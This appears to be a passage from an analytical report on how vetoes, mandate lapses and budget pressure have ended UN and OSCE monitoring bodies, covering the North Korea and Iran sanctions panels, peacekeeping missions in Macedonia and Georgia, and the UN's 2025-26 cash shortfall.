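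But Russia had its own expert on the panel, who, like the Chinese one, routinely challenged colleagues' evidence and analysis. Russia's proposed end date for the sanctions also did not address its complaint, because the same experts would have kept using the same methods for another year. China's proposals at least dealt with the panel's reports. If the sanctions were failing, the Council had more need of experts who could show where they were failing, as the panel had with the oil deliveries.

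The American representative stressed that the Council had renewed the mandate unanimously for fourteen years. Russia had therefore long accepted a panel with this membership and these sources, even in March 2022 and March 2023, during its full-scale war in Ukraine. The quality of the panel's work could still have declined in its final year, but the most obvious change that year was in what it was investigating, since the suspected arms shipments began in the summer of 2023.

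Russia had other reasons to use its veto. It had already used it in 2023 to protect friendly governments in Syria and Mali, and since 2019 it had been trying with China to ease the sanctions on North Korea, according to Eagle News' *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN’s N.Korea sanctions*. Russia may have wanted both to weaken sanctions on a partner and to avoid an investigation. The veto served both aims, so the vote alone doesn't show which mattered more.

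### Was Russia judging its own case?

South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Five governments called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea "and by Russia itself" in their *Joint Statement Following Russia's Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024), published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations.

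Nebenzia replied that Western states had revealed that they wanted the panel so they could spread "unfounded insinuations" about Russia. He added that the United States, which had used its own veto four times in five months to protect Israel, had no right to lecture others. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't answer the objection that Russia was a suspect and its vote alone ended the inquiry. Japan and South Korea, which both sat on the Council that year, were hardly neutral about North Korea either, but neither could have closed the panel alone.

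Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes, and under Article 52(3), which covers settlement through regional organisations. This rule does not apply to Chapter VII, the basis for sanctions and other coercive measures. Security Council Report explains that the states that drafted the Charter understood that the major powers should be able to block enforcement action that might involve their own armed forces.

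The panel existed to help enforce Chapter VII sanctions, so Russia was legally free to vote. One could argue that the Council should treat the panel's renewal as a Chapter VI decision because investigators coerce nobody. Even then, Russia would have had to abstain only if it was a "party to a dispute". The Council was considering North Korea's weapons programme. Russia was suspected of buying some of the weapons, but its dispute with Ukraine was a separate agenda item.

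Council members rarely observe the duty to abstain, even when it applies. Between 1946 and 1951, India abstained under the rule four times, the United Kingdom three times and Egypt once. The legal scholar Enrico Milano found sixteen failures to comply from 1952 to 1990. In a rare later case of compliance, Argentina did not vote in 1960 on a resolution about Israel's removal of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

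Russia's vetoes on Ukraine have revived interest in the rule. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in 2024, UN members called for full adherence to it, and nine states outside the Council did the same at a Council debate in November 2025. The scholar Akira Kato argues that long disuse has not abolished the rule. Others disagree about when a matter is a "dispute" rather than a "situation", to which the rule may not apply.

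Reformers have suggested several ways to bring the rule back into use:

- The Council could formally announce that it will apply the rule again, though the permanent members have little reason to agree.
- The General Assembly could define "dispute" and "party to a dispute", or ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion.
- Penholders could cite Chapter VI in their drafts, so that a party could not claim that the rule did not apply.
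- All UN members could sign a pledge to abstain when the rule requires it.

None of these proposals would have stopped Russia from voting on the North Korea panel's renewal, because they would revive a duty to abstain that does not cover decisions under Chapter VII. Extending that duty to Chapter VII would require amending the Charter, and Russia could block the amendment by refusing to ratify it. States could write a broader voluntary pledge, but it would bind only those that signed it.

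### The committee without its investigators

The 1718 Committee can still gather evidence from governments, other UN bodies and independent researchers. But it works by consensus, so Russia or China can stop the chair from inviting a speaker or asking a state for information. Green and colleagues thought a bold chair with enough political capital might still find ways to gather information, but would probably face fierce resistance from both countries.

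The Council itself is less constrained because its members do not need consensus to hold a meeting. On 28 June 2024, at the request of France, Japan, South Korea and the United States, it held an open briefing on North Korean arms transfers, according to Security Council Report's *August 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024). The speakers were Nakamitsu and Jonah Leff, head of the weapons-tracing organisation Conflict Armament Research. Such a meeting can put evidence on the public record, but guest speakers have no Council mandate to keep investigating.

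The committee's work still comes before the Council every 90 days. China had secured a change to 120 days in the draft resolution, but Russia vetoed the draft. The August 2026 discussion was due to be held behind closed doors. The committee had no chair, so Denmark, the Council's president that month, was likely to present the report, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea)* (2026). The latest committee document that Security Council Report listed was the panel's final report of March 2024.

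Other sources replace some of the panel's reporting. The MSMT, a monitoring team that eleven states formed outside the UN, covered arms transfers to Russia in its first report in 2025. Some Council members appear to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate. Several members want to restore the panel, but that would require a resolution that Russia does not veto.

North Korea's weapons programme has continued to grow. In April 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, reported "very serious" advances, including a probable new uranium enrichment plant, and estimated the arsenal at a few dozen warheads. The loss of the panel explains at most a small part of this growth, because North Korea carried out more than 30 ballistic missile tests in 2023, when the panel was still operating.

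Losing the monitors has more clearly limited what the Council can find out. On 25 July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy alleged that Russia was preparing to receive another 30,000 North Korean troops and that North Korea was about to supply it with new missile launchers. Before May 2024, the committee could have asked its experts to examine such a claim and question all three governments. It now relies on what governments and outside researchers choose to provide, and can ask for more only if Russia and China agree.

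## Iran: sanctions that return unless the Council votes otherwise, and a panel that needed renewal

Most Security Council members hold that UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, even though two permanent members, Russia and China, opposed them. Russia and China deny that the sanctions came back. The Council had decided ten years earlier that they would return unless it voted to keep them lifted. A Panel of Experts returned with the sanctions, but its mandate needed renewal, and Russia and China vetoed the renewal in September 2026.

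### How resolution 2231 reversed the default

Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, several of which imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to limit the programme in return for sanctions relief. The deal is called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA).

The governments most worried about Iranian cheating saw a risk that if Iran broke the deal after the sanctions were lifted, any permanent member could veto the new Council resolution needed to punish it. Galbraith recounts that these governments therefore insisted on a procedure that let a single participant bring the old sanctions back.

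The Council put the procedure into resolution 2231. Paragraph 7 ended the six earlier resolutions once the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that Iran had taken certain agreed steps. Paragraphs 11 and 12 made this reversible:

1. A participating state notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
2. Within thirty days, the Council votes on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.
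3. If the Council does not adopt such a resolution, the earlier resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The notifying state can stop the process by withdrawing its notification within the thirty days.

In the second step, the Council votes under paragraph 11 on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief, and the sanctions return if the draft fails. France can therefore bring them back with a veto, whereas in an ordinary vote on restoring sanctions, Russia could use its veto to preserve the relief. Any permanent member still in the deal can restore the sanctions alone by sending a notification and then voting no. Germany can also send a notification, but it has no veto, so it needs either a permanent member to vote against the draft or seven members to withhold their support. The European Union cannot start the process, because the resolution gives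 that right only to states.

The procedure was due to end with resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025. If nobody had used the procedure by then, the sanctions would stay lifted. Because of the thirty-day wait, a state that wanted them back had to act by about mid-September.

### Why a single state got this power

Galbraith calls a clause like this a "trigger termination". It authorises someone other than the Council to end all or part of a resolution. (What the trigger ends here is the sanctions relief.) She divides such clauses into three components:

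| Component | In resolution 2231 | Other possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Who may trigger it | Any state participating in the deal | Two permanent members, a majority of the Council, the Secretary-General |
| On what standard | The state's belief that there is significant non-performance | Anything from complete discretion to a precise test |
| After how long | Thirty days | At once, or after months or years |

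The Council had used narrower triggers before. In resolution 1267, for instance, it decided to end certain sanctions on the Taliban once the Secretary-General reported that they had handed over Osama bin Laden. Others could have checked that fact, whereas the trigger in resolution 2231 depends on what one government believes.

Galbraith's argument that an easy way out helps a resolution to pass applies to triggers as well as sunset clauses. A state that holds a trigger can use it at any time instead of waiting for the fixed date in a sunset clause. The trigger also gives that state more influence while the resolution is in force, because the other parties know the state could use it if they ignore its complaints.

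The Iran deal supports her argument, since the doubtful governments made the trigger a condition of lifting the sanctions, but it is only one case. She expects single-state triggers to remain uncommon. A permanent member that strongly wants a resolution may prefer no resolution to one that a rival can end at will. She also thinks a trigger is lawful only if something protects against arbitrary use, and that resolution 2231 met this test "with little room to spare". She recommends higher thresholds for most future resolutions.

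### The thirty days in 2025

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the procedure in August 2025. Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran had restricted the IAEA's access.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The E3 notify the Council |
| 8 September | South Korea, the Council's president that month, introduces a draft to keep the sanctions lifted |
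| 19 September | The draft fails, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions |
| 26 September | A Russian and Chinese draft to extend resolution 2231 by six months fails by the same vote |
| 27 September, 8 p.m. in New York | The thirty days end and the earlier resolutions apply again |
| 18 October | The date on which resolution 2231 was due to expire |

Sources differ on whether the sanctions returned on 27 or 28 September because midnight in Greenwich is still the evening before in New York.

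When South Korea introduced its draft, it did not schedule a vote because talks on an interim deal were continuing, according to Security Council Report (2025). The E3 had offered to extend resolution 2231 if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 9 September Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation. Russia said this showed good faith, while France said Iran had still not taken specific steps or been open about where 450 kilograms of enriched uranium were.

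Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for both drafts, and Guyana and South Korea abstained both times, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* and *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The other nine members voted against. Three of them were permanent members, so either draft would have failed even with nine votes in favor.

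These votes also show how much the reversed default mattered. If the nine members that opposed further relief had needed an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions, they would have had exactly the nine votes required, but Russia or China would surely have vetoed it. Iran would then have kept its relief, even with every member holding the same views.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions returned

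After the second vote, Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia and China made three arguments against the procedure, and China also addressed who was to blame.

Before the first vote, Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said that the E3 had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, according to Mishra (2025), in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. He also said that the E3 had broken the deal by imposing unilateral sanctions and so could not use its penalties. Russia and China concluded that resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and that this took Iran's nuclear programme off the Council's agenda for good. China also blamed the United States for leaving the deal in 2018 and putting Iran under "maximum pressure", saying this had left Iran no choice but to scale back its compliance.

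The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, replied that paragraph 11 required only that a participating state notify the Council of an issue it believed to be significant non-performance. France added that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded every limit in the deal.

The E3 have the better case on the text. Russia's strongest point is that the deal said a participant should go through the dispute procedure, which takes up to 35 days, before notifying the Council. But paragraph 11 of the Council's resolution does not repeat that requirement. Even if the E3 had skipped a step, that probably would not void their notification.

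The argument that a state in breach cannot use the deal's penalties has some support in general legal principle. But applying it here would require the participants to agree first on who had broken the deal, and the drafters had made one state's belief the standard to avoid needing such agreement. China's account of the American withdrawal may explain why Iran stopped complying, but it doesn't affect whether France was entitled to send a notification.

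The UN also acted as though the sanctions had returned. On 28 September it reissued its list of people and companies under the asset freeze, and the European Union quickly issued regulations to apply the sanctions, according to Iran Watch (2025). These steps did not oblige Russia and China to change their position. The Council can settle a legal disagreement only by another decision, which either side could veto.

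### A panel with no experts

The restored resolutions brought back two bodies that had stopped working after the 2015 deal, the sanctions committee and its Panel of Experts. The committee, called the 1737 Committee after the resolution that created it, has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*. The panel's mandate ran until 26 September 2026.

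The panel never had any members. Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the Council had no experts all year because appointing them required consensus. Russia and China had rejected all eight candidates.

The committee barely functioned. It should have reported to the Council every 90 days, but it missed its first two reports. In June 2026 Colombia, the Council's president that month, drafted one covering all nine months since the sanctions returned. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the draft apparently stated that the committee had held no meetings, had not approved an American proposal to update the sanctions list, and had objected to none of the thirteen requests it received for exemptions from the asset freeze. It apparently also noted that Russia and China had responded to each request by writing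 that they did not recognise the committee. Russia and China then objected to the draft, so the committee could not adopt it.

The thirteen requests are a small piece of evidence that the sanctions had some effect. Someone held money that the freeze covered, or wanted to pay it out, and thought they had to ask the UN first.

Members that recognised the committee could still get the subject discussed, because permanent members cannot veto votes on the agenda. In March, June and September 2026 the Council voted 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, to hold a meeting on the committee's work. Each side could repeat its position at these meetings, but the Council could not use them to appoint experts or add names to the sanctions list.

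According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the dispute also prevented members from agreeing on who would chair any of the Council's subsidiary bodies that year, so the North Korea committee had no chair either. It repeatedly delayed the Council's monthly programme of work as well.

### The vetoes of 17 September 2026

The United States proposed extending the panel's mandate to September 2027, and the Council voted nine days before the mandate was due to expire. Russia objected to the meeting itself, arguing that its agenda item no longer existed. France, which was presiding, answered that the resolution that established the panel had been in force again since September 2025, as the Secretary-General had acknowledged, and that the Council therefore had to act on the panel's renewal (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel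 in contentious session*).

Eleven members voted for the draft, Russia and China voted against it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, although Somalia had voted against further relief for Iran a year earlier.

Nebenzia said Russia had opposed the extension because it considered the committee illegitimate, according to *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions*, from Iran's Mehr News Agency. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said such a controversial draft would damage the Council's unity and hinder diplomacy, according to Tehran Times' *End of the 'unipolar order'*. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since February, and talks on a settlement were deadlocked.

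The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, gave a different explanation, saying the experts "would have shined the light" on banned cooperation between Iran and its partners and that Russia and China wanted to suppress reporting on their own activities, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring*. In June the United States had alleged that Russia had repeatedly acquired ballistic missiles from Iran and had sent it attack helicopters in January 2026, according to a VOA editorial. Both transfers would breach the restored resolutions. These claims come from a government at war with Iran, and the panel could have tested them.

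Russia had a legal reason to oppose the panel, apart from any wish to hide arms deals. It had rejected the snapback from the first day, and voting to renew the panel would have contradicted that. But it could have abstained without contradicting itself. Russia and China had let thirteen exemption requests through while stating in writing that they did not recognise the committee, and they could have issued a similar statement when abstaining on the panel. They maintained that no panel existed, so by their own account renewing it would have changed nothing. The vetoes therefore suggest that they also wanted to prevent the monitoring, but don't show which of them had more to hide.

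The United States lost little by forcing the vote, since the mandate would have lapsed nine days later anyway. Afterwards it said it would stop trying to set up the panel within the committee and would focus on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated, both of which Russia and China can also block.

The vetoes also led to a General Assembly meeting, at which the British ambassador, Sarah MacIntosh, said that the panel would no longer operate but that the sanctions remained "binding on every Member State". *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026) reported her remarks on 1 October. The vetoes ended the panel's mandate and removed the legal basis for trying again to appoint its experts. They did not interrupt any monitoring, because Russia and China had already prevented monitoring by refusing to approve the experts.

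### What the reversed default protected

The reversed default let the sanctions return without the consent of Russia or China. The sanctions have no end date, so neither country can end them by vetoing a renewal. Lifting them would require a new Council resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto. Governments that accept the snapback can cite a binding Council decision when they freeze an Iranian account or seize an arms shipment.

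Paragraph 12 did not protect the panel, because it restored the old resolutions as they had been, and those gave the panel a limited term. The drafters could have added that the panel would return for as long as the sanctions did. This would have prevented the veto of September 2026, but the panel would still have had no members. Unlike a legal obligation, which can take effect automatically, a panel cannot start work until someone appoints its experts. To protect the monitoring, the drafters would also have needed a way to appoint experts without the committee's consensus.

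No default rule could make the permanent members agree that the sanctions exist. The split between sanctions and monitors resembles the one over North Korea in 2024, but in that case Russia demanded an end date for the sanctions, which made sense only if they were in force. On Iran, the permanent members disagree about whether there are any sanctions to monitor. When the United States says that Russian helicopters breached resolution 1929, Russia can answer that the resolution ended years ago. A panel report might have established whether the helicopters arrived, but it could not have made Russia accept that the delivery was illegal.

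The wording of the trigger probably made this dispute harder to avoid. The Council had relied on a report from the IAEA, a technical body, to lift the sanctions, but it relied on the belief of one participating state to bring them back. If the trigger had required an IAEA finding that Iran had exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium, Russia and China could not have argued that the E3 were unfit to use it. They might still have rejected the result, and the governments that insisted on the trigger in 2015 would probably have refused to depend on anyone else's finding. Those governments got a procedure that no opponent could block, but Russia and China now treat its result as void.

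## Peacekeeping and observer missions ended by a single veto

The Iran panel had no experts serving when its mandate ended, but two earlier vetoes closed missions with people in the field. China ended UNPREDEP, the UN's preventive force in Macedonia, in 1999, and Russia ended UNOMIG, the UN's observer mission in Georgia, in 2009.

| | UNPREDEP (Macedonia) | UNOMIG (Georgia) |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Deter attacks, watch the borders with Albania and Yugoslavia, report arms smuggling | Monitor the 1994 ceasefire between Georgia and Abkhaz separatists |
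| Strength | About 1,050 troops | 129 military observers, 16 police officers |
| End of mandate | 28 February 1999 | 15 June 2009 |
| Proposed extension | Six months | Two weeks |
| Vote (for–against–abstaining) | 13–1–1 on 25 February (Russia abstained) | 10–1–4 on 15 June (China, Libya, Uganda and Viet Nam abstained) |
| Stated reason for the veto | Macedonia was stable, and the UN needed the money elsewhere | The 2008 war had overtaken the old mandate, and the draft cited a resolution Russia rejected |
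| Apparent reason | Macedonia had recognised Taiwan | Russia had recognised Abkhazia, and may not have wanted observers there |
| Aftermath | NATO troops remained in the country; an insurgency began in 2001 | No regular international monitoring inside Abkhazia |

### Macedonia and the quarrel over Taiwan

The Security Council first authorised troops for Macedonia in 1992, to keep wars elsewhere in the former Yugoslavia from spreading there. The mission was the UN's first preventive deployment, in which peacekeepers arrive before any fighting. By early 1999 Yugoslav forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels in neighbouring Kosovo. Secretary-General Kofi Annan recommended extending the mission for another six months, and Macedonia's government asked for the same.

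In late January, however, Macedonia had established diplomatic relations with Taiwan, which China regards as its own territory, and China broke off relations in response. The day before the vote, China announced that it would use its veto, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China Vows Veto of Macedonia Force Renewal*.

China's ambassador, Qin Huasun, gave other reasons. He said that Macedonia had stabilised, the force had met its original goals and Africa needed the UN's limited resources more (United Nations, *Draft Resolution Supported by 13 Members; China Votes Against; Russian Federation Abstains*, 1999). He also argued that preventive missions should not be open-ended (IPS, 1999).

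Those reasons don't explain the timing. China had allowed every earlier extension, including one in July 1998 that added troops, and the violence in Kosovo had since worsened. The force cost about $4 million a month. Canada's ambassador said that bilateral concerns unrelated to the mission seemed to have compelled the veto, though he also blamed Macedonia for starting the dispute. Qin called the accusations against China "totally unfounded". China never admitted the link to Taiwan, but it is hard to find another change between July and February that would explain the vote.

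The dispute lasted until June 2001, when Macedonia cut ties with Taiwan and restored relations with China. If the Council had renewed the force in July 1998 for three years instead of six months, the next vote would have come just after the dispute ended.

### Whether the force would have prevented the fighting

NATO began bombing Yugoslavia less than four weeks after the mandate ended. Hundreds of thousands of people fled from Kosovo into Macedonia, but the fighting did not spread there. NATO already had troops in the country, which a 1999 AIM report from Skopje noted in its title, *UNPREDEP Is Leaving, But NATO Is Here!* Annan had said that the Council should review the extension if NATO's plans affected the UN force's role. There is therefore little sign that the veto did much harm in 1999.

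In 2001, ethnic Albanian insurgents fought the Macedonian army and police for several months. That March, The Washington Times (2001) recalled the veto and Annan's warning that violence in Kosovo could have serious repercussions for Macedonia.

UNPREDEP had recently doubled its observation posts and patrol bases to 16, all along the borders with Albania and Yugoslavia, and might have noticed fighters and weapons crossing from Kosovo. Its civilian staff might also have helped, since they had been encouraging dialogue between political parties across ethnic lines.

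But the peacekeepers could only watch and report, with no authority to stop or search traffic. They had seen smuggling but had found no direct evidence that it involved arms. By 2001 tens of thousands of NATO-led troops were in neighbouring Kosovo, and they did not prevent the insurgency. The vetoed draft would have kept UNPREDEP in place only until August 1999, so the mission would have needed four more six-month renewals to still be there in March 2001.

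The veto probably deprived Macedonia of some early warning, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that UNPREDEP would have prevented the fighting. Preventive missions are hard to judge even while they are running, because the same calm can support opposite conclusions. In the debate on the veto, Argentina took Macedonia's calm as proof that the force was working, while China took it as proof that the force wasn't needed.

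### Georgia and the reference to resolution 1808

Abkhazia, in north-western Georgia, broke away in a war in the early 1990s, and UNOMIG had been there since 1993. In August 2008 Russia and Georgia fought a war over South Ossetia, another breakaway region. Russia then recognised both regions as independent states, but most governments still considered them part of Georgia.

The Council extended UNOMIG twice, for about four months each time, while members looked for a new mandate. By then, wording had become contentious. In May 2009 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon left Abkhazia and the mission's name out of the title of his report, and some Council members questioned his right to do so, according to Security Council Report's *June 2009 Monthly Forecast* (2009).

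The seven sponsors of the two-week extension avoided naming Georgia in their draft, which referred only to "the United Nations mission". But its preamble recalled resolution 1808, in which the Council had affirmed Georgia's territorial integrity in April 2008, before the war. Russia wanted that reference removed. Its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, offered an extension to 15 July, two weeks longer than the sponsors proposed, with a general mention of all relevant resolutions instead. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Mandate of Georgia Mission* (2009) records his complaint that the sponsors had "preferred poison to medicine".

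France answered that Russia had co-sponsored the February extension, which contained the same reference. Russia had recognised Abkhazia more than five months before that extension, so recognition alone can't explain why it found the reference unacceptable in June. Churkin replied that the Council could not keep extending the mandate on the old terms when the political situation had changed.

The sponsors' position was not much easier to defend, since a mention of "all relevant resolutions" would have included resolution 1808 anyway. They may have feared that dropping a reference from earlier texts would look like a concession on Georgia's borders, but they risked the whole mission to keep it. For anyone who mainly wanted observers in Abkhazia, Russia's text was the better choice that evening, even if it only delayed the veto by a month.

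The vote came a little less than six hours before the mandate expired. China's delegate thought members should have used the remaining time to keep negotiating. No second text passed, unlike after the Bosnia veto of 2002. Ban ordered the mission to stop work the next day.

Georgia's ambassador, Alexander Lomaia, said instead that Russia wanted no witnesses to its troop movements and ceasefire breaches. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Churkin offered a one-month extension, and the Abkhaz leader, Sergei Bagapsh, said he favoured extending the mission and objected only to the wording, according to RFE/RL. The two motives are also hard to separate, because a new mandate on Russia's terms would have made the observers' access depend more on authorities that Russia supported.

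### What Georgia lost with UNOMIG

Georgia's government predicted more instability, more human rights violations and less reliable information. The prediction of more instability looks too pessimistic, since Georgia and Russia have not gone back to war. If UNOMIG had stayed, it would have deserved only limited credit for the peace, because its unarmed observers could not stop Abkhaz forces from driving Georgian troops out of the upper Kodori valley, which it monitored, in August 2008.

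The prediction about information came true. DFWatch (2026), a Georgian news site, reports that international access to Abkhazia and South Ossetia has been minimal since the war and that no organisation has established regular monitoring there. The Council of Europe (2026), Europe's main human rights organisation, said its staff could not get in while preparing their latest report on the conflict.

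It is much harder to tell whether abuses became more common after UNOMIG left, because no resident international observers remained to produce comparable reports. The ceasefire was already fragile in the mission's last months, and people's movement across the line was already limited. The lost access also can't all be attributed to the veto, since the Abkhaz authorities, who keep out European monitors, might eventually have restricted UN monitors too.

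### What the EU monitors can and cannot do

The EU had deployed the European Union Monitoring Mission in Georgia (EUMM) in September 2008, before UNOMIG closed, under the ceasefire agreement that ended the war. It has around 200 unarmed monitors, who patrol day and night near the boundary lines with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. Its mandate covers the whole of Georgia, but the authorities in both regions have never let it in, according to the EUMM.

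The monitors can therefore observe Georgian forces and villages on the Georgian side, and some of what happens along the line. They learn about the other side from public sources and people who cross. In OBCT's *The EU’s mission contributing to stability in Georgia since 2008*, a spokesperson said this gave them "a reasonably good picture" of security and humanitarian conditions. These sources may be adequate for events that many travellers see or hear about, but they are a poor way to check what is inside a military base, and they miss anyone who cannot travel or is afraid to talk. UNOMIG's observers had worked on both sides of the ceasefire line.

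The EUMM has also taken on some of the work of preventing incidents from escalating. The mission and a representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) run regular meetings in the village of Ergneti, near South Ossetia, where the sides discuss detentions and other incidents. The 135th meeting took place on 22 October 2026, according to the EUMM.

The EU mission also has a fixed term, and every EU government must agree to renew it. Russia has no vote, so it could not end the mission by blocking a renewal, but the authorities it supports could still decide where the monitors went. In December 2026 the EU extended the mandate for two years, with a budget of €51.3 million, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report.

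### When the host government wants the mission to leave

Macedonia and Georgia wanted their missions to stay, but Mali did not. The Council had sent MINUSMA, a peacekeeping mission, to Mali in 2013 after armed groups seized the north of the country. On 16 June 2023 Mali's foreign minister, Abdoulaye Diop, told the Council that the mission should leave without delay. Two weeks later members unanimously adopted resolution 2690, which ended the mandate that day and gave some 13,000 peacekeepers until 31 December to withdraw.

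MINUSMA closed without a veto, and even the members that regretted the closure voted for it. They had little choice, because peacekeepers need the host government's permission for flights, visas and supplies, and few countries will send troops to a place whose army wants them gone. A renewal would have extended the mandate, but the mission would have become steadily less able to carry it out.

Open-ended mandates could have protected only some of these missions. If UNPREDEP had had one, China could not have closed the force alone, and Macedonia would have kept cooperating with it. An open-ended mandate would not have helped MINUSMA. The case of UNOMIG is less clear, because Georgia consented to the mission but did not control Abkhazia. Russia would have had no renewal to veto, but it could have encouraged the Abkhaz authorities to shut the observers out.

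An agreed closure gives a mission time to leave. MINUSMA had six months, whereas UNPREDEP's mandate ended three days after the veto and UNOMIG's ended a few hours after.

### The OSCE, where every state can block a renewal

The OSCE has 57 participating states in Europe, Central Asia and North America. It decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision and none has a special veto.

A lapse is more likely when more states can block a renewal. Suppose each state has a 0.1% chance of opposing a given renewal, independently of the others. About 0.5% of renewals would fail with five vetoes, as in the Security Council, and about 5.5% with 57, as in the OSCE. The real risk is much less evenly spread, though. Russia blocked the renewals in both Georgia and Ukraine.

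In December 2008 the OSCE's 56 members failed to agree on the future of its mission in Georgia (OSCE 2008). In the State Department's *U.S. Statement on Closure of OSCE Mission in Georgia* (2008), the United States accused Russia of deciding "effectively to veto" an extension that the overwhelming majority supported. Russia wanted separate missions for Georgia and South Ossetia, which would have implied that South Ossetia was a separate country. The mission's mandate ended on 31 December, although members later agreed to keep a group of monitors until the following June.

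Greece, which chaired the OSCE in 2009, then tried to avoid the question of South Ossetia's status. Its proposal named neither Georgia nor South Ossetia but said that monitors could move freely across the ceasefire line. Russia rejected it in May. According to media reports cited by Security Council Report, Russia's counter-proposal removed free movement and required the agreement of the "relevant authorities" instead. Russia's objection even to a text that left the names out gives some support to Lomaia's charge about unwanted witnesses, but it is not conclusive, because requiring South Ossetia's permission was also a way of treating it as a state.

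The closure reduced monitoring less than the mission's size suggests. The mission employed about 180 people, but the OSCE had authorised only eight to monitor South Ossetia, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *OSCE Mission in Georgia on Its Death Bed*. Those eight left during the war and Russia did not let them return, so the mission had lost access to South Ossetia months before its mandate ended.

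The Ukraine mission was far larger, with nearly 1,000 observers, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. The OSCE sent it in March 2014, at Ukraine's request and with Russia's agreement, to report on security and help the parties talk to each other. Members renewed its mandate every year. The last term ended on 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion. *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine* (Liechtenstein, 2022) reported that day that Russia had refused to join a consensus on another year.

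The mission kept only its administrative functions while talks continued. On 28 April the OSCE announced that it would close the mission, saying Russia's position had left it no choice (OSCE, 2022). It had already evacuated nearly 500 observers because of the fighting. A renewal would have preserved a mission that could return after a ceasefire, but could not have put unarmed observers back on the front line that spring.

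## Disabling a monitoring body through its budget, staff and appointments

A government can stop a monitoring body without waiting for a renewal vote. The body also needs money, staff and usually approval of its leaders, and other governments decide each of these separately from the mandate. For example, the Iran panel had a valid mandate for a year but never had any experts.

### From a mandate to a paid investigator

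The Security Council can create a monitoring body, and so can the Human Rights Council, a group of 47 states in Geneva that sets up inquiries into abuses. But the General Assembly controls the UN's regular budget.

| Step | Who acts | How the money can shrink or stall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost estimate | UN Secretariat | Estimates too little, or nothing for an added task |
| Budget proposal | Secretary-General | Asks for fewer posts than the mandate needs |
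| Review | Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) | Recommends further cuts, or no money at all |
| Negotiation | Fifth Committee, on which all 193 members sit | Any state can propose to defund a mandate, and a majority can agree |
| Adoption | General Assembly | Can still change the Fifth Committee's text |
| Payment of dues | Each member state | Pays late, in part or not at all |
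| Release of cash | UN Secretariat | Freezes hiring and releases only part of the approved sum |

The ACABQ is an advisory body, but when the Fifth Committee cannot agree on a human rights mandate, it often approves whatever the ACABQ recommended. This happened with the 2026 budget, according to *UN80 reform* (2026), by the International Service for Human Rights, an advocacy group. The Secretary-General had proposed cuts under UN80, his programme to make the organisation cheaper and simpler. The ACABQ recommended further cuts, and the Fifth Committee largely accepted the combined package. The ACABQ's members are formally independent experts, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Members Try Defunding Budgets Human Rights Work* (2022) cited diplomats who said that some, including the Chinese and Russian members, appeared to follow their governments' instructions.

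Open attempts to defund mandates have been less successful. During the same talks, Russia and China led a motion to remove all funding from 18 Human Rights Council resolutions on investigations in countries including Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Russia itself. The motion failed, as has every similar attempt so far, according to ISHR's *Defunding human rights*. Democracy Without Borders reports that ISHR believes such proposals still help their sponsors by making the ACABQ's cuts look moderate. This is plausible but hard to check because the talks are closed. China's mission to the UN called an earlier ISHR report on these budget fights "groundless", according to the Taipei Times (2025).

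### The cash shortage of 2025 and 2026

An approved budget permits spending, but the cash comes from dues that the UN charges each member. The United States' share is 22% of the regular budget. The main penalty for not paying is that a state loses its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two full years of dues. On 15 September 2026 the United States paid $725 million, which removed the immediate threat to its vote, but it still owed $1.31 billion, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026).

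The UN received 76.7% of its regular dues for 2025 and ended the year with a record $1.57 billion unpaid. Human Rights Watch's *UN Financial Crisis Threatens to Halt Human Rights Work* (2026) attributed about 95% of the shortfall to the United States.

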